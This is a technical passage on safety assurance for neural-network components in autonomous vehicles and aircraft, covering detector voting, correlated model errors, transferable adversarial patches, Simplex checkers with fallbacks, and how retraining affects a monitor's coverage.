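Labelled images play the same role for neural networks as the common specification does in N-version programming. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian, every network trained on that image learns from the same error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports missing objects in the original labels of four widely used datasets, COCO, Cityscapes, KITTI and Pascal VOC.

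Training data can have gaps even when its labels are correct. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) examines two detectors with different architectures, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN. Both rarely detected small pedestrians because they had been trained on few small objects.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares several pedestrian detectors trained on the CityPersons dataset. All the detectors missed people standing with their legs together, as people waiting at a crossing often do, more often than people in mid-stride. They also missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, although straight arms were three times as common in the images, so adding more examples may not be enough. In terms of the difficulty function, these pedestrians are harder inputs for all the detectors.

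The backgrounds in training images can matter too. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving golf cart in a small room, using a panel with a printed picture of a car instead of real traffic. The picture had a wide white border, and the network often classified the whole panel as a bed. They think this probably happened because the network's training images showed objects in other surroundings. A second network trained on the same images could easily make the same mistake.

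### Voting on detected objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence. Three detectors may return lists of different lengths, so the voter first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Collect the boxes from all the detectors.
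2. Group boxes that have the same class and overlap sufficiently.
3. Keep or discard each group according to how many detectors contributed to it.

Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two detectors each draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high around the same pedestrian, one 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Nagao and Machida require at least 0.5, so these boxes match. With an offset of 15 pixels, the overlap would fall to 0.45 and they would not match. If the pedestrian is far away and only 8 pixels wide, an offset of 3 pixels is enough to prevent a match.

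Detections can also fail to match because their classes differ. If three detectors find the same person on a scooter but classify him as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a motorcyclist, their detections form three groups of one. A majority vote discards all three, although every detector reported someone in the road.

In the third step, the voter may keep a group if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or if all did. Nagao and Machida call these rules affirmative, consensus and unanimous. With three detectors, the consensus rule requires two.

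The voter may also have to merge the positions. One method, weighted boxes fusion, averages them, weighting each by its confidence. If one box has its left edge at pixel 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and another at pixel 110 with a confidence of 0.6, the merged edge is at pixel 104.

### When two detectors miss the same pedestrian

Suppose detectors A, B and C examine the same street scene.

| What is in the scene | Detectors that report it | One report is enough | Two reports needed | Three reports needed |
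|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement | A, B, C | Found | Found | Found |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | A | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Cyclist in deep shade | None | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Reflection of a person in a window | B | False report | Discarded | Discarded |
| Person on a poster | A, C | False report | False report | Discarded |

Networks B and C both miss the pedestrian behind the van, so the majority vote discards network A's correct report. The vote also accepts the person on the poster as a real pedestrian. The vehicle might therefore brake for the poster and drive on towards the pedestrian behind the van.

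Under stricter rules, the system misses more real people but makes fewer false reports. To compare the rules, suppose each detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and mistakes 5 per cent of lookalikes, such as posters and reflections, for people. In the first and last columns of figures, the detectors are assumed to fail independently. In the middle column, they are assumed to miss only half-hidden pedestrians, who make up a tenth of the total, and each detector misses half of these at random.

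| Rule | Missed per 1,000 pedestrians, independent | Missed per 1,000 pedestrians, only half-hidden ones | False reports per 1,000 misleading places, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One of three | 0.1 | 12.5 | 143 |
| Two of three | 7 | 50 | 7 |
| Three of three | 143 | 87.5 | 0.1 |

If the detectors' misses are independent, a majority vote reduces them by a factor of about seven. If the misses all involve half-hidden pedestrians that each detector misses half the time, voting does not reduce them, because the majority also misses these pedestrians half the time. Acting whenever any one detector reports a pedestrian still reduces misses, but it nearly triples false alarms. A missed pedestrian is usually much worse than a needless stop, so a rule that treats the two errors alike is hard to justify for a slow vehicle that can stop safely.

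### Seven detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida wanted to measure how much a group of detectors could achieve before choosing a voting rule. For each image, let *O* be the set of all objects, including those that exist only in a false report. Let *E*ᵢ be the objects that detector *i* gets wrong, either by missing them or by reporting them falsely. Their two measures are

Cov_OD = 1 − average of |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂ ∩ … ∩ *E*ₙ| / |*O*|

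Cer_OD = 1 − average of |*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ| / |*O*|

Cov_OD is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and Cer_OD is the share that all of them get right. In the street scene, at least one detector is right about every object except the cyclist, so Cov_OD is 0.8. All three are right only about the pedestrian on the pavement, so Cer_OD is 0.2. The share of objects that any vote gets right lies between these two values.

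A voter may be unable to reach the upper limit. To get four of the five objects right, it would have to accept a report from A alone about the pedestrian behind the van, reject one from B alone about the reflection, and reject one from both A and C about the poster. Of the three rules, the unanimous one gets the most objects right, with three, although it misses the half-hidden pedestrian.

Nagao and Machida took 2,000 images from a camera on a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They first ran up to five detectors on each image, adding them in a fixed order. The table also gives the mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more real objects and makes fewer false reports.

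| Number of detectors | Objects that all got wrong (1 − Cov_OD) | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

The shared errors decrease much more slowly than they would if the detectors failed independently. Five independent detectors, each with the first detector's error rate, would all be wrong on only about 0.03 per cent of objects.

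The scores are clearly higher than that of the first detector, YOLOv8n, but only the consensus vote among four detectors beat the best single detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588. Nagao and Machida then added two more detectors and tried all 35 groups of three. The best majority vote scored 0.571, still below RetinaNet. With the affirmative rule, the best group of three reached 0.593.

Combining detectors with different architectures reduced shared errors more than adding detectors with similar ones. Three detectors from the YOLO family were all wrong on 13.1 per cent of objects, while two detectors of different types, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7.1 per cent.

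However, adding a poor detector can raise Cov_OD. A false report that only one detector makes counts as an error that the others could correct, so it increases *O* without adding to the shared errors. If a fourth detector in the street scene missed the cyclist and reported five nonexistent objects, Cov_OD would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. This may help explain why SSD, the weakest of the five original detectors, is in both the pair and the group of three with the highest Cov_OD.

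In another test, one detector processed images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. Cov_OD rose from 0.806 to 0.903, but the consensus score fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The researchers scored all five cameras against the objects visible in the centre view, and boxes from cameras further to the side may not line up with those objects. The result is therefore weak evidence about a vehicle that converts all detections to road positions before voting.

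### Traffic signs and weighted votes

Classifying a traffic sign requires only one answer per image, so there are no bounding boxes to match. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, on the same German collection of signs. They rated how dangerous each possible misclassification would be. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is severe, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is fairly harmless.

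In the preferred method, weighted soft voting, each network gives a probability for every type of sign. The voter multiplies each probability by the network's weight, adds the results for each type and chooses the type with the highest total. The weights depend on how dangerous each network's errors were on half of the test images, and the other half was used for evaluation. In one split, the weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

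They also tested adversarial inputs, images that an attacker has altered to mislead a network. The stronger of two attacks, projected gradient descent, makes small changes to the pixels in several steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. The table shows the results of this attack at its higher setting, on about 6,300 images.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
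|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 33 | 41.6% | 614 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 20 | 51.3% | 310 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 16 | 51.1% | 169 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 324 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

On unaltered images, the weighted soft vote was only slightly better than EfficientNetB0 alone. In another split of the images, the vote made 11 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 17. This is encouraging, but the difference is only six signs.

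Another method, a weighted vote on the networks' final answers, can amount to using a single network. With a weight of 0.573, EfficientNetB0 outvotes the other two even when they agree. On the split shown in the table, this method had the same accuracy and number of severe errors as EfficientNetB0 alone.

Gao and colleagues compare the votes' accuracy under attack only with that of AlexNet, the weakest network, which makes the gain look like 21 percentage points. The gain over VGG16 is 11 points. The weighted soft vote still made less than a third as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0, but the majority vote made nearly twice as many. One likely reason is that the majority voter used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed. A vehicle could instead treat such a disagreement as a warning.

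Even with the best vote, the system misread more than a third of the altered signs. Gao and colleagues also describe no attack aimed at all three networks together, though someone who knew the system could attempt one.

### Large models that choose the same wrong answer

Buying models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

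Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. Better versions were also less independent in the programming contests.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem with forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

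In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model reached 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, and models that were wrong did choose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Unequal quality may also have contributed, since weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's.

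These tests used written questions, so they are only indirect evidence about vehicles. *Hidden Clones* (2026) is more relevant because it studied 17 models that interpret images as well as text. Judged by their errors, the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.86 independent voters. A single pattern accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in their errors, which alone limits that number to about three. Models from the same family had the most similar errors.

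Choosing dissimilar models can reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' texts, then compared this with how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. A developer who chose the pair with the least similar texts might roughly halve the excess agreement.

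### Inputs that mislead several networks

An attacker may not need to know which networks a vehicle uses. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests printed patches that hide a pedestrian from a detector. A patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time against YOLOv2, which has a similar design. Patches made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time against Faster R-CNN, which works differently.

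Adversarial patches made for the D-DETR detector fooled YOLO detectors about 74 per cent of the time, but patches made for YOLO detectors fooled D-DETR only 16 to 62 per cent of the time. If a vehicle took a majority vote among D-DETR, a YOLO detector and Faster R-CNN, a patch that fooled D-DETR would often fool the YOLO detector too and defeat the vote.

A different architecture does not always give this much protection. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches transfer strongly between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. For traffic signs, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that images made to fool one network fooled another at rates of up to 74 per cent, although one of the four networks largely resisted images made for the other three.

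Ordinary disturbances can have a similar effect without an attacker. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined natural image noise with patches that had not been designed for object detectors. Faster R-CNN's mAP, out of 100, fell from 37 to 34 with the patches alone and to 21 with both patches and noise. With both, YOLOv8 fell from 37 to 16 and YOLOv11 from 46 to 26. Such noise could weaken every camera-based version in a vehicle at once.

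### Disagreement as a warning

A classifier normally has to choose one of its known classes, even for a picture unlike any it has learned from. A second network gives the system a way to output "undecided". Doran and Reif compared a simple network, which misread 1.6 per cent of handwritten digits, with a more complex one, which misread 0.42 per cent. Their percentages imply these counts for the 10,000 test images:

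| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Both right | 9,823 |
| Only the complex network right | 135 |
| Only the simple network right | 17 |
| Both wrong, with different digits | 6 |
| Both wrong, with the same digit | 19 |

If the networks had failed independently, both would have been wrong on fewer than one image. They were both wrong on 25, and a comparator would have missed 19 of these.

Comparing the networks is still useful because it stops 23 of the 42 wrong digits that the complex network alone would deliver. As an acceptance test for the complex network, the simple one therefore has a false-accept rate of 45 per cent, and it also rejects 135 correct answers, or about 1.4 per cent. A parcel-sorting robot could send the undecided parcels to a person, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs a safe fallback while its networks disagree.

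### Unlike sensors

Different sensors can fail for different physical reasons, and varying a network's weights or architecture cannot provide this kind of diversity. Low sun may blind a camera while a radar still measures distances. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts objects in driving data by whether a camera-only detector, a laser-only detector, both or neither found them. Distance also affects the two sensors differently, because the laser receives fewer reflections from a distant object while the camera captures it in fewer pixels.

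Such sensors only partly replace each other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging them by the abilities and failure conditions they cover, not by their number. A laser scanner might confirm that something is in the road but be unable to read a speed limit sign. A vehicle may also have enough sensors overall but too few covering one area beside it.

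*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns of faults that affect the data before the system combines them, such as frozen images, delays and wrong calibration. If a camera's calibration is off by half a degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to one side. If the camera and a second sensor both measure the pedestrian as 50 centimetres wide, their outlines overlap by only 6 per cent. A voter that requires 50 per cent treats them as two objects, each reported by one sensor, and may discard both, although each sensor has detected the pedestrian and appears to be working.

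Retraining can also weaken the protection. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, which raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 per cent. But among about 170,000 test items, it now misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. If the same happened to a camera network, it might begin to miss objects that the laser scanner also misses, even as its average performance improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this, but they advise against assuming that versions fail independently and recommend care after every retraining.

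### Rare hazards

The experiments support redundancy most clearly for ordinary errors, on which the versions often differ. The evidence is much weaker for rare hazards. If a dangerous scene occurs once in 100,000 images, a test with 2,000 images has a 98 per cent chance of containing none. Training data may also contain few or no such scenes, and this gap affects every version trained on that data.

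deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, are more optimistic. They propose methods from distributed computing that tolerate components with arbitrary or even malicious behaviour. To tolerate *f* such components, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1, and they recommend different architectures, training data and suppliers. In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a harmless plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on.

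They intend this to show how a consensus corrects one mistaken module. But the vote would be the same if the object were a person and the other four modules had made the same mistake. The formula does not cover that case, because with five modules it allows for only one faulty module. The car could instead brake whenever any module reports a person. If each module independently made a false report at 5 per cent of misleading places, the car would brake at 226 of every 1,000 such places, compared with 50 for a car with a single module.

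## Learned controllers with a checker and a fallback

Engineers can let one capable but unproven controller, such as a neural network, drive the vehicle, check it continuously, and give control to a much simpler program when the check fails. Voting among neural networks, by contrast, still leaves neural networks in control. The simple program can be one that only stops the vehicle, as long as engineers can show that it does this reliably.

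Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, presents it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. The NASA proposal to keep an old flight-control program as a backup for a new one had much the same aim. Run-time assurance is a broader term for checking a controller during operation and intervening if necessary.

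### Checking where a command leads

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program runs first. Trusted code lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any, and then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower, verified program sorts the items. This is a recovery block with an acceptance test that no wrong result can pass.

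A controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering angle of 3 degrees is correct. Simplex therefore checks the state the vehicle would be in after the command. If the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, Simplex allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the fallback takes over from the vehicle's present position and speed. This is forward recovery, as with the rover that had two planners, because the system does not return to an earlier state.

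The fallback can also do much less than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. A main controller might take passengers across a city, while the fallback can only pull over.

Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal control program is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary program uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal program should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary program can keep it stable. The unproven controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up.

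Sha's 2001 paper also dealt with how to spend a limited budget. It concludes that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity, according to Foo's seminar slides on the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Suppose a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort spent on it, and a complex controller built with the whole budget fails on 1 trip in 1,000. If two complex controllers share the budget equally, each fails on 2 trips in 1,000, and with independent failures and a perfect checker, both fail on 4 trips per million. If the second controller is a tenth as complex, it fails on 0.2 trips in 1,000, and both fail on 0.4 per million. Engineers may also be able to verify a program that simple, which would make it unnecessary to estimate its failure rate.

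### When the checker has to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car 10 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 25 metres per second is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable.

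Suppose the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs 0.2 seconds to react. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the car needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 25 × 0.2 + 625/12 = 5 + 52 = 57 metres.

If the checker rejects the main controller's command 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, the car travels 5 metres before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (33 kilometres per hour). The checker correctly found the command unsafe and the fallback worked as designed, but the switch to the fallback came about 0.3 seconds too late.

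Even 57 metres is too little in practice. A checker that runs ten times a second can't intervene between checks, when the main controller might accelerate. Designers commonly shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and on the time between checks. The table shows how much this and other uncertainties add to the required distance at a measured speed of 25 metres per second.

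| Conditions | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| Braking at 6 m/s², 0.2 seconds to react | 57 m |
| The same, with 0.1 seconds between checks and acceleration of up to 3 m/s² | 61 m |
| Braking of at least 5.5 m/s², with a speed error of up to 0.5 m/s | 64 m |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 83 m |

The safety argument assumes that the car starts in a recoverable state. The checker accepts a command only if the car will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. At that check, either the next command also passes or the fallback takes over while it can still stop the car. The argument holds however badly the main controller behaves, but it depends on correct values for the braking, the delays and the position of the obstacle.

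One formula is not enough for bends and moving traffic. The checker can calculate every position and speed that the vehicle might reach in the next moments, given the uncertainties, and switch to the fallback if any of them would be unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this method to Simplex while the vehicle is driving. Larger uncertainties make the set of reachable states larger, so a cautious checker will also stop many manoeuvres that would have ended safely.

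The fallback also has to be available when the checker switches to it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple program and that the simple program always runs on time. If the two programs share a processor and an overloaded network delays the brakes by another 0.8 seconds, the car travels 20 metres further.

### When the fallback is not safe either

Which states are recoverable depends on what the fallback can do. If the fallback can only brake, a car on a level crossing cannot recover, because it would stop on the tracks. The checker then has to keep the car from entering the crossing until there is room on the other side, or the designers have to provide a fallback that can drive off the tracks.

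In other cases, the checker could not have acted earlier. If a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of the car in the example, braking only reduces the speed at impact to about 14 metres per second. Designers can avoid this by making the checker's calculation account for people who are not yet visible. If someone could emerge from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 12 metres per second or less. That limit depends on an assumption about what may be behind the van, and assuming a person behind every van would make the car very slow.

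The fallback may also contain a design fault. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes two schools of thought on this. One requires engineers to verify the fallback, the checker and the switch thoroughly before use. The other makes no assumption about the fallback and checks its plans during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, follow the second approach. For a robot, it could work like this:

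1. The main controller proposes the next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts where this command would leave the robot and ends with the robot at rest.
3. The checker simulates the command followed by the plan.
4. If both are safe, the robot carries out the command and stores the plan.
5. If not, it follows the plan it stored in the previous cycle.

The fallback can itself be a neural network, because the robot never carries out a bad plan from it, although such a plan does make the robot stop needlessly. In a case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks flew simulated groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof applies only to the checker's model of the aircraft. If a robot's real brakes are weaker than those in the checker's model, its stored plan may end in a collision.

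### Switching back

Once the fallback has slowed the car, the main controller's commands will soon pass the check again. If the system switches back at once, the main controller may accelerate towards the same obstacle until the checker intervenes again, so that the car alternates between braking and accelerating. To prevent this, designers can require a larger margin for switching back than for switching away. In the braking example, the fallback might take over at 61 metres but return control only when the road is clear for 80 metres and the main controller's commands have passed the check for two seconds.

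The main controller may also need to be reset before it takes over again. Its stored plan and any running totals became out of date while the fallback was driving, as happens to an outvoted version in N-version programming. If a design fault caused the rejection, the same inputs may trigger it again, so a system might limit how many times the main controller can return on one trip. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches.

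Bloomfield and colleagues had the opposite problem with their self-driving golf cart. After a single brake signal, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. The distance measurements were inconsistent from one image to the next, so the cart sometimes sent a brake signal when the object ahead was at a safe distance. They proposed making the cart react only after several brake signals in a row. This filters out isolated errors but delays braking. With ten checks a second, waiting for a third signal takes 0.2 seconds, which adds 5 metres to the 57 in the braking example.

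### What the checker has to trust

Some checks need only the vehicle's own measurements. A car taking a curve with a 100-metre radius at 25 metres per second accelerates sideways at 625/100 = 6.25 metres per second squared, which is too much for most wet roads. A checker can reject that steering command from the speed and steering angle alone. This check works equally well whether or not the main controller is a neural network, but it uses no data about obstacles, so it would accept a smooth course towards a pedestrian.

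To prevent that, the checker needs to know where the pedestrian is.

| Check | What it relies on | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration within the grip of the tyres | Speed, steering angle and an estimate of grip | Any collision course within those limits |
| Stopping distance to objects the main system has found | The main system's perception | Any object the main system overlooks |
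| Stopping distance to the nearest laser reflection | A separate sensor and simple processing | An object outside the scanner's view or with weak reflections |
| Judgement of the camera image by a second network | The same camera and another learned component | Errors that both networks share |

The second row is deceptive. Engineers may be able to prove that the stopping-distance calculation is correct, but if the main system's list of objects omits the pedestrian, the checker will correctly calculate from that list that the road is clear.

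*Certified Control* (2021) states that a checker can guarantee safety when the rest of the system cannot interfere with it and the check itself is sufficient. Perception makes the second condition difficult to meet. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore applies the Simplex architecture to perception instead of control, and lets the learned and safety-related parts cooperate more closely than Neural Simplex does.

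A separate sensor helps only if it reliably detects what the main sensor misses. The golf cart's safety monitor included a laser scanner to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot and override the main system if they were too close. In the laboratory, the scanner sometimes missed these obstacles or measured their distance poorly. Bloomfield and colleagues had to move an obstacle before the scanner could detect it and send the brake signal. Even then, the recorded data showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier. These problems had not appeared in their virtual tests, which used simulated sensors.

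### Detecting unfamiliar input

A checker might also monitor the main network's input and trigger the fallback when the input differs too much from the training data. The simplest signal is the network's own confidence, but Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, warn that it is unreliable. Networks tend to be overconfident, and a common type can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from its training data.

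This happens because the network gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities according to the differences between them. Scores of 2 for "road" and 1 for "pedestrian" give "road" a probability of 73 per cent. In networks of this type, scores can keep growing roughly in proportion as the input moves further from anything familiar. If both scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the probability of "road" rises to over 99.99 per cent, although the network has learned nothing about such images.

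Developers can train a separate monitor instead. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that runs beside the main component, takes the same inputs and predicts how risky that component's output is. If the risk is high, the system can switch to a fallback or restrict its operation. However, because the two share inputs, mud on the camera lens affects both. The monitor is also learned, so its specification has the same gap as the main component's.

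A checker that detects unfamiliar input can miss most of a network's errors and raise many needless alarms. Suppose 2 per cent of images are unfamiliar, and the network misreads 10 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the others. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 29 per cent of the errors, because the rest occur on familiar images. Nine out of ten of its alarms would be needless, because the network reads those images correctly.

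Willers and colleagues point out that the usual measures count a pedestrian missed 500 metres ahead of a slow car the same as one missed directly in front of it, although the consequences differ. A monitor with a good score might therefore catch mainly errors that would never have caused an accident. To find out how useful it is, developers have to measure how many accidents it prevents in the complete vehicle and how often it interrupts a safe trip.

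### Retraining can weaken the checker

A good checker would allow a convenient safety argument. If the main controller causes a dangerous situation once in 10,000 kilometres and the checker prevents 99.9 per cent of the resulting accidents (its coverage), the car has one accident in 10 million kilometres. Developers could estimate the two numbers separately, which takes far less driving than measuring the accident rate directly. They could also keep the same coverage figure after retraining the controller.

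In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show that this last step is wrong. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five successive versions. The checker was a conventional program that used a simulated laser scanner to find obstacles and commanded emergency braking if one was too close. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations.

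The researchers first recorded each drive without the checker until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the drive and enabled the checker's braking two seconds before any recorded crash. This ensured that the checker faced exactly the same situation, which earlier braking might have kept from arising. This timing also meant that the checker could prevent crashes but never cause one.

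The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without the checker.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no checker | Coverage | Crashes per km, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | Fifth | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
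| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | Second | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice as many of both | Fifth | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better than the second at every level of traffic, but when the checker was added, the car crashed more often with the fifth version. In the worst case, with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version caused 26 per cent fewer crashes than the second without the checker and 18 per cent more with it. If developers had used the coverage measured with the second version to predict the accident rate of the fifth, their estimate would have been 39 per cent too low on average.

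A checker's coverage can fall even as the car becomes safer. Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations, 80 with stopped cars ahead and 20 with cyclists from the side, and the checker handles 90 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second. It prevents 76 accidents and misses 24. If retraining removes 60 of the situations with stopped cars, coverage falls from 76 to 55 per cent because half of the remaining situations involve cyclists, but accidents also fall, from 24 to 18. If the retrained controller also causes ten more dangerous situations with cyclists, accidents rise to 26, more than before retraining, although the total number of dangerous situations has halved to 50. Developers therefore need to know which kinds of mistake have become more common, as well as the total number.

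Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the checker together after every change. They do not offer their numbers as a prediction for real cars. Even the best version crashed about once every 3 kilometres in normal traffic, and a mature controller may change in other ways during retraining. With the checker, the fifth version was safer than the first at every level of traffic, so further training did not always make the combined system less safe. But the study gives one clear example of coverage changing, which is enough to refute the assumption that it stays the same.

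### A collision-avoidance network backed by a table

For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, developers can determine in advance exactly where a network is wrong. Once a second, the system looks up another aircraft's position and movement in large tables to find one of five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables come from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft.

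The tables are too large for most avionics. Even a greatly reduced version needs 4 gibibytes of memory or more, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, while the latest version of one flight management computer has 512 megabytes. *Policy Compression* proposed a neural network that approximates the tables and needs about a thousandth of the memory.

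Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the network's errors were dangerous, because in some encounters an aircraft that followed its instructions would collide. They identified these encounters by working backwards from collisions. Most earlier research had examined single outputs, but they followed the whole loop, in which each instruction moves the aircraft and so changes the next input.

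A high average accuracy can hide such errors. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the networks perform much worse when the correct instruction is a turn than when it is "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away, the table gives "clear of conflict" about 95 per cent of the time, so a network that always gave this answer would seem accurate but be useless because it would never instruct a turn.

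Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, added parts of the original tables as a fallback for the network. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each a small range of distances and angles. For each box, they used verification tools to try to prove that the network could give only instructions that the table also allows. If the proof failed, they stored that part of the table. In flight, a check module selects the table if the current encounter lies in a stored box and the network otherwise. The study covered only one combination of aircraft speeds and one vertical situation.

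Unlike the checkers described so far, this one runs before the network and does not have to assess its output. This is possible because the table specifies the right instruction for every encounter, whereas no such table exists for recognising pedestrians.

Christensen and colleagues built hybrids of this kind for two simplified systems, one that commands turns and one that commands climbs and descents. They compared the networks with every entry in the tables and stored each entry that a network got wrong, rather than proving properties of boxes.

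| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries compared | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored entries | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

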